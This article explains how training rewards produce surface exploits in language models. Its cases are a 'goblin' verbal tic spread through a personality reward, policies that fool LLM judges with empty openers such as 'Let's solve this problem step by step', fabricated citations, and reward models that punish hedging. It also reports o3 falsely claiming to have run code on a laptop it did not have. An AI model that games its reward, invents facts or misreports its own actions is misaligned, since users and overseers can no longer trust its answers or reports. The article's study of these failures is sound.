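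The system prompt explained part of the concentration, since a request to be playful and nerdy might lead a model to mention goblins. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the policy had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared how the reward signals had scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, favouring answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI does not say how much higher it scored them.

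OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned the creatures without it. The team tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though presumably from a much lower base without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

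In the example of the reassuring line, the reward model did not distinguish between the prompts. Here the developers had separated the prompts themselves, but the policy still carried the habit from one group to the other. Restricting a reward to the prompts it suits therefore does not guarantee that the habit will stay there.

OpenAI also describes a loop through which later training can strengthen a tic:

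1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The policy writes this word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on these examples writes the word more readily still.

The last two steps don't require a reward, because once the word is in the fine-tuning data, a model can learn it by imitation even if the developers have removed the original reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". After investigating further, it added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tic words.

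To fix this, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

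OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added a line to Codex's instructions as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the line forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction suppresses the word without changing the trained habit. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without it.

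The instruction did not fully hide the habit either. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes users who had connected GPT-5.5 to the agent tool OpenClaw and found that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people also found the instruction in Codex and joked about it before OpenAI published its explanation.

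The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is good but incomplete. The concentration under Nerdy, the reward comparison and the parallel rise over training all support it. But the account comes from the developer alone, gives no absolute rates, and does not report a training run with only the reward removed. GPT-5.5 shows that the habit could persist after the personality was gone, but not how much of it came from the reward and how much from the fine-tuning examples.

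The order of discovery also matters to anyone planning an audit. OpenAI contrasts the case with bugs that show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. Here the first clue was a set of complaints about tone, not goblins specifically. The word count that followed covered only suspected words, and it would have missed the creatures if one researcher had not had a hunch and spoken up.

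### When a habit stays where it was trained

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026) ran controlled tests of how such habits spread. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers that always contained the word "Goblin". Each run used one system prompt for all its training examples, and they then measured how often the model used the word under other prompts. They repeated this with 15 system prompts and three other habits, including sycophancy, producing 120 fine-tuned models in total.

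How far the habit spread varied widely with the training prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit also appeared under most other prompts. With some of the more unusual training prompts, it was largely confined to the prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no special instructions. The greater this distance before training, the more narrowly the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

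They attribute this to the model's default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which also influences its behaviour when it plays another character, so training that changes the default affects every character it plays. As evidence, they first trained a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would with no special prompt, then taught it the habit. The gap between the habit's rate under the training prompt and its average rate under the other prompts fell from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points for "Goblin" and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy.

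On this account, rewarding a quirk is riskier when the personality differs only slightly from the normal assistant. We don't know whether the Nerdy prompt was that close to ChatGPT's default. The "Goblin" experiments also taught the word by imitation, from data that contained it every time, so they are more relevant to the fine-tuning steps of OpenAI's loop than to the reward that started it.

### Stock openers that pass for answers

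A stock phrase can also earn reward when a program or language model is supposed to check answers for correctness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They were training a policy on reasoning problems with known solutions. An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, received the question, the reference solution and the policy's answer, and output yes if the answer matched the solution or no if it didn't. A yes earned a reward of 1.

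The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." These openers often introduce a good solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct even when no solution followed.

The team then tested a range of judges on five sets of reasoning problems, using ten answers with no content. Six were openers, in four languages, and the other four were a blank space and three punctuation marks. A working judge should reject all ten. The table shows the share that each judge accepted, averaged over all problem sets and answers, and the highest share for any one answer on any one problem set.

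| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B (retrained by the team) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The averages understate the risk, because a policy in training can exploit a single phrase that earns reward. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all the empty answers to general questions, but on a set of competition mathematics problems it accepted a blank space as an answer 57.7% of the time.

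A larger judge was not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low error rates and agreed well with GPT-4o's verdicts, but the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote lowered the 72B model's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Hiding the question from the judge helped much more. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the 72B model's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that can see the question solves the problem and compares its own result with the reference, though the experiment does not establish this. Outside mathematics, many answers cannot be sensibly graded without the question, which limits the remedy.

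To fix this, the team trained a new judge, Master-RM, to reject empty openers. They generated solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. Master-RM rejected almost all the empty answers, although none of the test phrases had appeared in the added data. It agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

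This is a convincing fix for bare openers, but the evidence is weaker for ordinary boilerplate, where the stock phrase accompanies an answer instead of replacing it. The team did not test phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the result, and suggested that others do so.

The judges in the table are old, and newer ones may easily reject a blank space but can still miss subtler repetition. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training the small model Qwen3-4B with an existing judge-based reward method, RaR, raised a measure of repeated word sequences from 11.51 to 13.58. Some of the stories also contained stray non-English tokens. The paper's own method, which compares answers in pairs and introduces the grading criteria in stages, lowered the measure to 7.52. These are single scores for one small model, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect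 than for its size.

### Did human feedback cause "delve"?

The best-known verbal tic of language models is probably "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, compared the vocabulary of biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 2024. They looked for words that had become much more common for no obvious reason (unlike "omicron"), and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human scientists did. This left 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscores". "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

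People often blame human feedback for this, but the evidence is mixed. A popular version of this theory is that the raters came from countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is supposedly more common in everyday English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of texts from different varieties of English, although the collection was small. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. If anything, the participants preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was not statistically significant overall. They did mark down abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had already learned to associate the word with AI.

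A larger follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), came closer to supporting the theory. Juzek and Ward had a base Llama model and a post-trained version of it continue the same 9,853 half-abstracts, then compared the frequency of every word in the two sets of text. The post-training included direct preference optimisation. The verb "underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the post-trained model's, a 29-fold increase. Of the 814 words that the post-trained model used significantly more, 813 were also more common in its text than in the human originals.

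They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts similar in length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, 52.4% of which favored the abstract with more of these words.

A 52.4% preference is real but tiny. It corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096, which at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a feature by about 2.6. A 29-fold increase would require a beta of about 0.03. The abstracts in each pair differed in several of the words at once, so the preference for any one word was presumably smaller, and the required beta would then be even lower.

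"Nuanced" fits the theory even less well. Its frequency rose the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, although the starting figure rests on one or two occurrences. Yet raters chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when that version contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it did not.

Human feedback may still be a cause. Raters who worked before "delve" became a joke may have liked such words more than participants in 2024 or 2025 did. The words may also occur in answers that raters prefer for other reasons. But the two Llama models differ in more than preference training. Juzek and Ward point out that none of the other differences is known to cause overuse of words. That was fair when they wrote it, but the goblin case at OpenAI has since shown how a word might spread through fine-tuning examples written by another model.

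The same uncertainty applies to whole constructions. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) considers preference training probably the decisive cause of the overuse of "not X but Y", and names advertising copy and motivational posts in the pretraining data as another. It acknowledges that it infers this from studies of single words, since its own measurements compare human text only with the output of post-trained models, without a base model.

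For an audit, knowing how to find a verbal tic matters more than knowing its cause. Comparing how often each word appears in the output of two models, or of two checkpoints of the same model, requires no list of suspect words, so it could have flagged "goblin" given enough text. It also produces false alarms. "Radar" ranked high on Juzek and Ward's list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the post-trained model stayed on the subject.

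### When a repeated phrase is boilerplate

A phrase can be frequent without being boilerplate. A medical answer may need to repeat a drug's name, and many recipes should begin with heating the oven. When OpenAI checked its tic words, most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model's text with writing that has a similar purpose and audience, and asking in each case what the phrase does for the reader.

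An auditor can compare how often a phrase appears in answers to prompts that call for it and prompts that do not. Suppose a policy ends 30% of its answers to grieving users with "I'm here if you want to talk", and 2% of its answers to questions about tax. It uses the sentence far more often where it fits, even if 30% seems high. If the tax figure is 28%, the sentence barely depends on the user's situation. The overall frequency could be the same in both cases if the mix of prompts differed.

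To check a single answer for boilerplate, a reader can ask whether a sentence in it would fit an unrelated conversation. "Your feelings are completely valid" would fit thousands, while "That must be hard, especially so soon after the move" responds to one user's situation. A stock sentence may still be welcome once, so how often it appears also matters.

It is hard to say whether the newest models have fewer tics. Wu and colleagues reviewed the public models of eight developers up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the latest releases. Users reported both persistent stock phrases and clearer prose, and their experience varied with the task and the prompt. Counts of tics can also go out of date without warning. On 25 September, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version modified to reduce repetition, but kept the same name in its API. An auditor who sampled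 the model that week would need the date of each answer to know which version produced it.

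## Confident hallucination: invention that scores better than doubt

The model in the lighthouse example didn't know the date the user wanted, but it could have written "I don't know" instead of inventing one. Its training may have taught it to guess by rewarding guesses more often than admissions of ignorance. Or the reward model may have scored confident sentences above hesitant ones, regardless of what they claimed.

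These causes often act together, but they need different remedies. A search tool can supply a missing fact, but a model that scores higher by guessing will still guess when the search finds nothing. A benchmark that penalises wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess, but it has no effect on a reward model that gives lower scores to answers containing "I think".

### Why a model invents a fact it lacks

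*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out to prove that a language model would write some falsehoods even if its pretraining text contained none. Its main example is birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model has to remember it. But a model trained on thousands of sentences about birthdays can write a plausible one for anybody, even when it doesn't remember the date.

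The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors picked at random. A base model, meaning a model that has had only pretraining, can sort the pile: label a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. A base model that seldom wrote errors would sort well. For arbitrary facts that it has never seen, no method can sort well, so the model must write errors. The exact result is

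error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − delta

V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, V/E is small, since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Delta measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of training text that passes the 1/E threshold and the share of the model's own text that does. Pretraining pushes delta towards zero, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

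Kalai and colleagues derive a rough forecast from this. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data estimates how much the data left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The result doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise wrote "I don't know". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by other researchers that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The two claims are probably compatible, because that proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know".

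Models also make mistakes about things they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and used separate probe questions to check whether they knew the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly on 24% of the questions in its low mode (presumably with less reasoning) and on 6% in its high mode. For 61% of its wrong choices in the low mode, it had already answered both probes correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but it is very unlikely that all were. More reasoning apparently fixed most of these errors, which more training data would not have fixed.

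### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns on average

p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
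| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

When a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining, guessing raises the expected score, however low the chance of being right. Partial credit for abstaining discourages guessing much as a penalty for wrong answers does. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns a quarter of a point and a wrong answer earns zero, the model should guess only when its chance of being right is above 25%.

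Kalai and colleagues argue that the field mostly scores a wrong answer no lower than an abstention. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Under such grading, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

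Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. For a confidence target t, a mistake would lose t / (1 − t) points, which is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If the penalty is unstated, a model that abstains more often scores best when the penalty is harsh, and one that guesses more often scores best when it is mild. If the penalty is stated, one model can score best in every case by adjusting how confident it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues want this change made in the main benchmarks, because a few special tests for hallucination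 have little influence when dozens of others reward guessing.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much hallucination it explains. A benchmark score is not a training reward, so it can shape a model only indirectly, when developers choose data, methods and checkpoints that raise it. Kalai and colleagues do not measure that influence. Vempala, a co-author, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, his talk about the paper. The argument applies more directly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program often gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Wang and colleagues warn that such rewards encourage models to guess and to fabricate reasoning.

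Another difficulty for the theory is that accuracy grading gives a model little incentive to guess when it has almost no chance of being right. On a thousand obscure birthdays, a model that always guesses would get about three right, which would barely change its score. The incentive is much larger when the model has a 30% or 40% chance of being right. So accuracy grading explains confident guesses based on partial knowledge better than it explains pure invention, unless the habit of guessing spreads from questions where it raises the score to questions where it hardly does. That is plausible, given how far the word "goblin" spread, but the theory doesn't establish it.

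Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography can contain one false date among forty true statements. A model can also leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user means, or write "sometime in autumn" when it is unsure of the day.

A reward model can create a much stronger incentive to invent answers than a benchmark can. A benchmark has an answer key, so an invented birthday earns a point once in 365 tries. A reward model that hasn't learned the birthday can't distinguish the true date from a false one, so if it scores a plausible date above "I don't know", the invented date earns the higher score every time.

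### How reward models score doubt

Fein and colleagues tested whether the five reward models from their length experiment score answers lower for expressing doubt. They wrote each answer in two versions. The plain version began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

A reward model that can do the task should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer. The table gives results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Ideally, both columns would be close to 100%.

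| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scores above plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer scores above plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 37.6% | 46.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper, yet it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time. Across this test and three others, hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

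Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since a user with a simple question would rather read the right answer without preamble. But the penalty hardly depends on whether the reward model can identify the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it ranked wrongly.

A second test used stated levels of confidence. It follows work by Leng and colleagues (2025), who attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to possible answers and recorded how reward models scored them. Fein and colleagues changed the ratings to "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers. They attached each label to the right answer and recorded which one scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should give its top score to "high" on questions it gets right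 and to "low" on those it gets wrong. The correlation between the top-scoring label and the reward model's correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen models, and zero for DeBERTa.

The optimum formula from the first section can be used to estimate how much less a policy trained on such scores might hedge. Suppose a reference policy hedges 30% of its answers to questions on which it is unreliable, and the reward model favours unhedged answers as strongly as raters who pick them in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy hedges 0.7% of those answers. It makes the same mistakes as the reference policy but almost never warns the user.

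### Does RLHF cause inventions or only remove the doubt?

Training can produce a confident hallucination by removing the doubt from a false date the model already gave, or by getting a model that used to write "I don't know" to give a false date instead. A count of false statements will detect only the second change, because the first adds no new falsehood.

Some evidence goes against the idea that RLHF causes hallucination. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the prompt contained the facts, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can spot many of these errors, so a reward model can learn to penalise them, but an invented date for a minor museum is harder to catch.

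Some of the evidence that reinforcement learning harms calibration comes from two GPT-4 charts that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprinted. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options matched how often those options were right, but afterwards they matched less well. The charts show a change in the policy itself, which the tests of reward models do not. However, they cover the probabilities of the letters A to D rather than the wording of answers, and GPT-4 is an old model.

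The most detailed test of invention is Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which covers three families of open models, two built on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family has a base model and checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation, and at the end of training. Naboulsi asked all twelve models 900 questions about American federal cases, scientific papers and medical research. Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned real but little-cited ones, and others asked for works that do not exist.

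Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if any of its citations was invented or pointed to a real work that did not support the claim. For the little-cited works, the estimated rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the end of training. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, and the rate then levelled off. This suggests that a reward for confident answers was not the main cause, since that should have produced a large further rise in the preference stage.

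Human feedback may still be partly responsible. The examples used in fine-tuning may come from other models that developers had already trained on human feedback, as in the loop that spread "goblin". Base models also had fewer chances to invent citations, because only 5% to 21% of their answers contained any.

Naboulsi's clearest result came from changing the prompt without changing the models. The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

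| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also used a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked only for length. The fall among base models is less reliable, because a fourth base model he added later showed a rise.

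Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It chose the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. An evaluator who counts sources without looking them up would therefore reward fabrication. But learning to follow instructions could also explain the result, since a model that does so will produce two citations when a user asks for two. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and notes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

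The measurements also have weaknesses. Simple database look-ups agreed with hand-checked labels only 46% of the time, so Naboulsi had a language model with web search recheck most citations. The model tended to label real works as fabricated when its searches worked poorly, and he validated it against labels from a single person.

The case that RLHF removes signs of doubt is stronger than the case that it causes invention. Current reward models clearly penalise hedging, so training a policy on their scores should discourage it, but this effect still needs a direct test on recent models. The evidence on invention points to post-training as a whole, and to supervised fine-tuning more than the reward.

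### Inventing an action

Models make up actions they never took, as well as facts. *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025), a short news item, reports tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. In one conversation, o3 claimed it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. The model could use some tools, but it had no such laptop.

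A model's false claim that it ran code can be more harmful than a wrong date, because a user who believes it has a reason to trust the numbers and stop checking. The claim is also harder to check than a published fact, because no reference work records what a model did and the auditor needs the log of its tool calls.

The conversation shows that o3 made a false claim about its actions, but not why. Training may have rewarded correct final answers whether or not the model honestly described how it reached them, so a false claim to have run code could have earned the same reward whenever the answer was correct. A reward model that favors evidence of checking could also have encouraged such claims, as could imitation of people on programming forums, who often mention what they ran on their own laptops. To decide between these explanations, OpenAI would have to compare the rewards it gave answers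 with and without such claims, as it did for creature words.

Users had similar experiences with o3 in ordinary work, though anecdotes can't show how often this happened. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, thezvi quotes one user who complained that the model kept trying to put fabricated information into his email drafts.

### What a hallucination rate measures

According to the same news item, OpenAI tested its models on PersonQA, an in-house benchmark of questions about people, and found that o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions and o3-mini on 14.8%. The newer o3 hallucinated on 33% and o4-mini on 48%, so a more capable model can hallucinate more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, claims that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less.

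*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports a later experiment in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken a rule. The model's results on five hallucination tests imply that it hallucinated in about 42% of cases. Tests built to provoke hallucination naturally give high rates, so this figure does not necessarily contradict the claim of progress.

| Model | Test | What counts as a failure | Rate |
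|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Questions about people | A hallucination in response to the question | 33% |
| GPT-5 trained to confess | Five tests for hallucination | A hallucination, admitted or not | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low and high modes | Choice between two candidates | The wrong choice | 24% and 6% |
| Post-trained Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 models | Questions on law, science and medicine, with a request for citations | At least one invented or misused citation | 74% |

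None of these models is its developer's newest. The numbers aren't comparable enough to rank the models, because the tests differ in difficulty, in whether the model could abstain, and in what counts as one failure. For example, an answer with five citations has five chances to fail in Naboulsi's test, while a choice between two scientists has one.

Even on a single test, the hallucination rate depends on whether the evaluator divides by the number of questions asked or the number answered. If two models each get 100 questions, and one answers them all while the other abstains on half, the first model's errors are divided by 100 either way, but the second's are divided by either 100 or 50.

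| | Answers all 100 | Answers 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 40% | 10% |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | 20 | 40 |

The cautious model is less accurate, at 45% against 60%, but does better on every other measure, so a developer could truthfully advertise either model as the better one. The hallucination rate alone is not enough to judge a model, because one that wrote only "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. A useful report gives the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can apply the penalty that suits their own use.

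### Rewards for calibrated answers and checked claims

The simplest remedy is to penalize errors in the training reward. Several methods give points for right answers, subtract them for wrong ones and let the model abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that these methods fix a single tolerance for risk, though a quiz writer and a pharmacist checking a dose need different confidence thresholds. An earlier attempt to set the threshold in the prompt failed because the model did not learn to adjust its behavior to it. The 2026 paper proposes a training method to solve this.

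Another approach rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. Let "correct" be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. A reward of this kind is

correct − (q − correct)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when q equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.24 if it claims 95%. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

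This method never makes abstaining worthwhile, so the model still offers its poor guesses, but with low confidence ratings. Someone must then decide which ratings are too low to act on. The model also needs some internal sign of its own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which suggests the sign often exists. However, the confidence that current models state doesn't always reflect it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that one DeepSeek configuration was, on average, almost equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

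Developers can also repair the reward model. Fein and colleagues found a direction in its internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed that component before the model computed a score. The average loss of accuracy from hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. The repaired models still tended to score plain answers higher on questions they ranked correctly, but they now mostly scored hedged answers higher on questions they ranked wrongly. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed the same.

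A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" was less reliable. At full strength, it raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B was already better calibrated, and the correction probably removed useful information along with the bias.

OpenAI's confession training asks the model to admit errors after it answers, and leaves the answer itself unchanged. The GPT-5 version confessed in 93% of the cases where it hallucinated, but also in about a fifth of the cases where it had not. The method is weakest on errors the model doesn't detect, because it cannot confess to them.

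A policy can game most of these rewards by saying less or committing to less. If the reward model gives extra credit for doubt, the policy can put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of everything. The phrase then becomes boilerplate and no longer helps the user tell good answers from bad ones. An auditor can detect this by comparing how often hedged and unhedged answers are right. If the rates are the same, the hedges carry no information about whether an answer is right.

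Rewards for checked claims have the same weakness. To compute them, a program or a language model splits an answer into claims and checks each one against sources. Suppose a biography contains three claims that are each 95% likely to be true and seven that are each 60% likely. On average, 70.5% of its claims are true. The policy can raise that to 95% by deleting the seven doubtful claims, which removes an average of 2.8 false claims and 4.2 true ones. A policy can also make a claim vaguer. "The museum opened in the second half of the twentieth century" is true whether the year was 1963 or 1978, but it is of little use to someone who asked for the year.

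Adding up points for each claim, with 1 for a true one and minus c for a false one, removes the gain from silence. Including a claim then raises the expected score when its chance of being true exceeds c / (1 + c), the same threshold as for guessing. The seven doubtful claims are worth including when c is 1 but not when c is 3. But true claims now earn points even when they are useless, so a policy could pad its answer with twenty sentences like "Lighthouses guide ships at sea", each scoring almost a full point. Rewarding the share of true claims instead favours thin answers. An auditor checking a policy trained on either reward should count both the false claims and the true claims that answer the user's question.

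## What the usual metrics show while an exploit grows

A team training a policy can't read all of the policy's outputs, so it tracks metrics. Training itself produces the reward model's score, the KL distance from the reference policy, and the mean answer length. Win rates from an LLM judge, benchmark accuracy, and A/B tests take extra work. In an A/B test, a small share of users get the new model, and the team compares their reactions with those of other users.

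A surface exploit raises the reward model's score by definition, so a rising score isn't enough to tell it from real improvement. How the other metrics move depends on the exploit. The entries below are expectations based on how teams compute each metric, not results from a single training run.

| Signal | Padding | Boilerplate | Confident hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Rises | Rises | Rises |
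| KL distance | Rises, as it does for any change | Hardly moves if the phrase is rare | Rises a little as doubt disappears |
| Mean length | Rises | Rises by a few words at most | Flat, or falls as hedges go |
| LLM judge's win rate | Usually rises | Depends on the judge's taste | Rises if the judge can't check the fact |
| Accuracy benchmarks | Flat | Flat | Flat, or rises if guessing costs nothing |
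| User A/B test | Could go either way | Flat in a short test, since each user sees few repeats | Rises unless users check |

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a reward model's score can diverge from the true reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of these for testing, trained smaller reward models on the rest, and optimised GPT-3 policies against those smaller models. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both its score and the smaller model's score during optimisation.

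With d as the square root of the KL distance, and true reward starting from zero, they found

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a governs the early gain, and b governs how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data when they extended n to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

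To see what a training team would observe, take a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 in the second formula. Suppose also that the reward model's score rises by 0.5 for each unit of d. (In the experiments it eventually grew in roughly this way, though Gao and colleagues could not fit it well.)

| KL distance | d | Reward-model score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
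| 36 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 8 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 144 | 12 | 6.0 | 0.04 |

True reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), or about 4.5, which is a KL distance of 20. Between KL 16 and KL 64, the score doubles while the answers become worse than they were at KL 4. By KL 144, almost all of the improvement is gone. The score in the third column doesn't level off at the peak, so a team without the true reward in the fourth column would have no reason to stop.

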